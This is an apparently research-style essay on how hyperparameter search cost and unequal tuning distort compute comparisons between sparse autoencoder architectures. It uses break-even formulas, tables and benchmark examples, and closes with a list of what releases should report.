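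Small savings take less extra search to cancel than large ones. The new architecture loses its advantage once $m_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $m_{\text{old}}$ by $(s-1)(1+m_{\text{old}})$. If the old architecture's search takes four full-sized runs, a 1.25-fold saving is cancelled by 1.25 extra runs in the new architecture's search, and an eightfold saving by 35.

Hyperparameter search can use more compute than a more efficient architecture saves on a single SAE. Switch SAEs often match TopK's error with a tenth of the compute, but Mudide and colleagues needed 22 runs to set the weight of the load-balancing loss, which TopK SAEs don't have. If those runs were all full-sized, and ignoring the tuning that both architectures need, one Switch SAE would take 2.3 times as much compute as one TopK SAE, including the search. A group would have to train at least three SAEs for the Switch design to use less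 compute overall. However, Mudide and colleagues found that results don't depend much on this weight and suggest a default value, so a later group could probably skip the search and keep the whole saving.

### How many SAEs share one search

If a group tunes once and then trains $N$ SAEs of equal cost, the saving becomes

$$s\,\frac{N+m_{\text{old}}}{N+m_{\text{new}}}$$

and approaches $s$ as $N$ grows. To find the break-even point, it is easier to put all costs in the same unit. With $c$ for the cost of one SAE and $S$ for the cost of the search, the new method is cheaper when

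$$N > \frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the old method uses 1.0 unit of compute per SAE and 2 units for the search, and the new one uses 0.6 units per SAE and 10 for the search. The new method uses 8 more units for the search but saves 0.4 per SAE, so it uses less compute in total only for more than 20 SAEs.

| SAEs trained | Old method | New method | New as a share of old |
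|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10.6 | 353% |
| 5 | 7 | 13 | 186% |
| 20 | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| 100 | 102 | 70 | 69% |
| 400 | 402 | 250 | 62% |

Comparing only the finished runs, without the search, would put the new method at 60% in every row. That is nearly right for the group with 400 SAEs, because the search is only 4% of the new method's total. For the group with one SAE, the search is 94% of the total, so choosing by the published figure would lead it to the wrong architecture and more than triple its compute.

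Which method takes less compute depends on how many SAEs can use the same settings, and that may be far fewer than the suite contains. If the 400 SAEs cover 40 layers and the group has to repeat the search for each layer, the old method takes 480 units of compute and the new one takes 640. Each layer has only ten SAEs, half the number the new method needs to match the old one.

### OpenAI's baselines on GPT-2

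Gao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with three alternatives on GPT-2 small and listed the settings they tried for each. The third alternative, ProLU, zeroes activations below a learned threshold, much as JumpReLU does, and they tried two ways of estimating its gradient. If they tried every combination of settings, the three alternatives took 91 runs. The table gives the compute, by the dense count, for SAEs with 32,768 latents, one of the widths in their comparison.

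| Baseline | Learning rates | Sparsity coefficients | Other choices | Runs | Tokens per run | FLOP for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 5 | 2 resampling periods | 40 | 51.2 billion | 6.2×10²⁰ |
| Gated | 3 | 5 | none | 15 | 38.4 billion | 2.3×10²⁰ |
| ProLU | 3 | 6 | 2 gradient estimates | 36 | 38.4 billion | 4.2×10²⁰ |

The total is about 1.3×10²¹ FLOP, or 0.4% of GPT-3's training compute.

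A group that searched this whole grid for one ReLU SAE with a particular L0 would discard 39 of its 40 runs and might still miss that L0. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs on either side of an L0 of 128 to compare architectures there. A TopK SAE has no sparsity coefficient, so a group that tried the same four learning rates would discard only three runs. If one run takes the same compute with either architecture, comparing only the runs that were kept shows no saving, but including the search shows that TopK takes a tenth of the compute, since it needs 4 runs instead of 40.

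The factor of ten depends on how wastefully the group searches for its ReLU SAE:

| Search for one ReLU SAE | ReLU runs | TopK runs | TopK's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 40 | 4 | 10 times |
| Learning rate and resampling at one sparsity coefficient, then the other four coefficients | 12 | 4 | 3 times |
| Software adjusts the coefficient during training | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| The same, without resampling | 4 | 4 | none |

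The last two rows are realistic. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the sparsity coefficient of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs during training until they reach a target L0. For its GPT-4 ReLU baselines, OpenAI dropped resampling and instead raised the sparsity coefficient gradually over the first 5% of training. So most of TopK's advantage in search cost comes from comparing it with an old way of tuning ReLU SAEs. The controller presumably took some tuning too, but other groups don't have to repeat it.

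TopK also needed its own search. Gao and colleagues tested the auxiliary loss, the initialization, the encoder offset and the normalization of the decoder, but didn't report the number of runs. They compared methods for reducing dead latents on SAEs with about 2 million latents, which take 64 times as much compute per token as SAEs with 32,768. If a single discarded run at the larger width used as many tokens as each ReLU baseline, it would have taken more compute than all 40 ReLU runs at the smaller width.

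That makes it impossible to tell whether TopK took little compute to develop. It does seem to take little compute to adopt, because a group can copy the auxiliary loss settings, which have little effect, and search only for a learning rate.

### Why the best of many runs looks better

A longer search also improves the result that a paper reports. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out by how much, for language-processing models whose settings a researcher picks at random. The best of $n$ runs scores $v$ or less only if every run does, so the chance of that is the single-run chance raised to the power $n$. With $V$ for the score of one run, the expected best score is

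$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big]$$

The expected best score from $n$ runs rises with $n$ even if the architecture stays the same. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four runs is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 40 is 2.2 above it. The best scores of two equally good architectures would therefore differ by more than a standard deviation on average if one had four runs and the other had 40.

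The ranking can also depend on the search budget. In one test by Dodge and colleagues, a simple logistic regression classified the sentiment of film reviews better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten tries, and the neural network did better with more. One try took 39 seconds for the neural network on a GPU and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so logistic regression would stay ahead up to a larger budget if the two were given equal time instead of equal tries.

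Small differences in SAE error can greatly change estimates of how much compute an architecture needs. In OpenAI's fit for GPT-4, the error above its floor falls with compute $C$ only as $C^{-0.084}$, so lowering this excess error by 1% takes 13% more compute, and lowering it by 5% takes 84% more. If extra tuning alone lowers a new architecture's excess error by 5%, the architecture will appear to need little more than half the compute.

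Something similar happened with optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten alternatives to AdamW, the variant of Adam usually used to train language models. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had reported that several of the alternatives were up to twice as fast, but many of those papers had run AdamW at settings copied from GPT-3. Tuning just the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

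A comparison with unequal tuning is still informative if the method with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving that method a larger budget wouldn't change the result. If the other method wins, the cause could be the method or the budget. In OpenAI's comparison, the ReLU baseline had up to eight runs for each sparsity coefficient and still did worse than TopK, so its loss is probably not due to too few runs, provided the grid covered good values. The Gated baseline had only three runs for each coefficient and roughly matched TopK at 32,768 latents, so it might have won with more tuning.

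Some optimizer benchmarks account for the number of tuning runs. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as an update rule together with the range of settings a user should search, and measures the expected best result after each number of runs. With only a few runs, an optimizer that is excellent at one precise setting can lose to one that is fairly good at most settings. Across nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable option, even with many runs. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) also tests optimizers at several tuning budgets, beginning with a single run. An SAE paper could similarly report which architecture is best after one, five and 20 runs.

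### How SAE benchmarks equalize tuning

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) avoid unequal searches by searching very little. They trained seven architectures on two language models at three widths, targeting the same six L0 values each time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a total of 252 SAEs. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and schedule. Since the suite includes every target sparsity level, no architecture benefits from having only its best run selected.

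Using one shared learning rate gives each architecture the same number of tries, but that rate may suit some better than others. Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. They conclude that using the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The benchmark also equalizes tokens rather than FLOP, so a Gated SAE gets more compute than a ReLU SAE of the same width.

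Tuning each architecture separately would have taken relatively little compute. By the dense count, training all 252 SAEs takes about 7×10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as two or three average Gemma Scope runs. Trying five learning rates for every SAE would take about 3.3×10²⁰ FLOP, less than half a percent of the estimate for Gemma Scope's released runs, if the group stored the activations. Choosing between the candidates on the full benchmark would take longer, because evaluating one SAE takes about 110 minutes on a consumer GPU.

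Later comparisons also mostly use the same learning rate across architectures, but handle sparsity differently. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tries six sparsity settings for each architecture. It sets a target L0 directly for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and uses a penalty for the others, which may miss the intended L0. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) accepts ReLU SAEs and models trained with ConSDL, a sparse-coding method, if they are within 15% of the target L0. If several qualify for either method, it keeps the one that scores best on two of the paper's quality measures. TopK SAEs are not selected this way because their L0 is fixed, so the rule could slightly favour ReLU and ConSDL.

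The number of runs in a grid can be misleading. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests TopK at six sparsity levels, so each level gets one try. Its 12 settings for an SAE with two penalties combine three values of one penalty with four of the other, which may give several tries at a similar sparsity. A fair count would include only runs that are candidates for the same reported result.

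Random seeds can also affect which variant scores best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than the noise. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner. A group that tries many variants once each and publishes the best may be choosing one that scored well because of its seed.

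Repeating the evaluation can change the scores even when the SAE stays the same. One common test predicts a text's category from a single latent. Chanin estimates that if two SAEs are each tested once this way, their accuracies must differ by more than 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. With many more datasets in the test, the threshold is 0.004. *SynthSAEBench* reduces the effect of random variation between training runs by using five seeds for each L0. Its SAEs train in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, so five learning rates with five seeds each would take six to eight hours. But the best settings for its artificial data may not be the best for a language model.

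### When someone else has paid for the search

A common reply is that the search only has to be done once. Once a group publishes its settings, others can copy them, and $m_{\text{new}}$ falls to nearly zero. The number of SAEs in the break-even formula is then the total across all groups. In the earlier example, 21 groups training one SAE each would together save compute with the new method if only one of them did the search.

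This is a good argument for adopting any method with a published recipe, old or new. If the search has already been done for the old method but not for the new one, the break-even point in the example rises from 20 SAEs to 25. Reusing finished SAEs can also spread the compute for a baseline over more than one study. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests all 252 benchmark SAEs without retraining them.

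A copied recipe may not fit a different model or a much wider SAE, in which case a group may have to search again or accept a worse result. Many researchers copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3, which saved them a search but made training a small model take up to twice as long as necessary. Copying a recipe can therefore lower $m$ but increase the compute used in every run.

Researchers also learn from failed runs. OpenAI's unstable runs on GPT-4 led it to adopt gradient clipping, and Anthropic later returned to a sparsity penalty it had set aside. Counting all of this work toward the new architecture and none toward the old one would be unfair, because earlier groups had failures too. Dodge and colleagues doubt there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair, since nobody can measure how much past experience has narrowed the search for a popular method.

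Discovery compute includes everything a group tried while developing its method, and it matters to someone who wants to know what the research took. Adoption compute includes only the search that a new user would have to repeat. A claim that one architecture takes less compute to use should count adoption compute for both architectures. The 22 Switch SAE runs count as adoption compute if the default weight doesn't work on other models, and as discovery compute otherwise.

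### What a release should report

Researchers seldom publish enough information to calculate either cost. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tuning runs and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

Conference checklists haven't ensured that papers fully report their compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) answers "No" to the NeurIPS question on whether it gives enough information about compute, and notes that an appendix lists the hardware and some runtimes. *BaCP* (2026), a paper from outside SAE research on removing weights from neural networks, gives a better answer. It reports a sweep of 540 runs on a single A100 and states that each step of its method runs four networks, while the baseline runs one. It also states that the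 project used more compute than the paper reports, including an earlier set of discarded runs.

For an outsider to check a claim that one SAE architecture is cheaper than another, the release would need at least the following for each architecture:

- the width, vector length and number of training tokens of the released runs, and how many there were
- the same details for tuning runs, abandoned configurations and failed runs, with the point at which any failed run stopped
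- the settings tried, including random seeds, and which ones came from earlier work
- the rule for choosing the published SAEs, and the score of every candidate
- whether the FLOP count is dense or skips inactive latents, and how many times the group ran the language model to generate activations

The individual scores are more useful than a single summary because readers can apply whichever estimator they prefer. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the usual estimate of the expected best score is too low on average, showed a case with 25 runs where using it leads to the wrong winner, and offered an unbiased alternative. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions.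 All of these methods assume that the researcher picked the settings at random, so for a grid or a search by hand the scores are only a rough guide to what another group could expect.

A company that keeps its model's size secret could still publish $m$ for each architecture. The search runs and the released runs use activation vectors of the same length, so the length cancels out of the ratio. Anthropic could report that its search took, say, three times as much compute as training the released SAEs without revealing anything about Claude's size.
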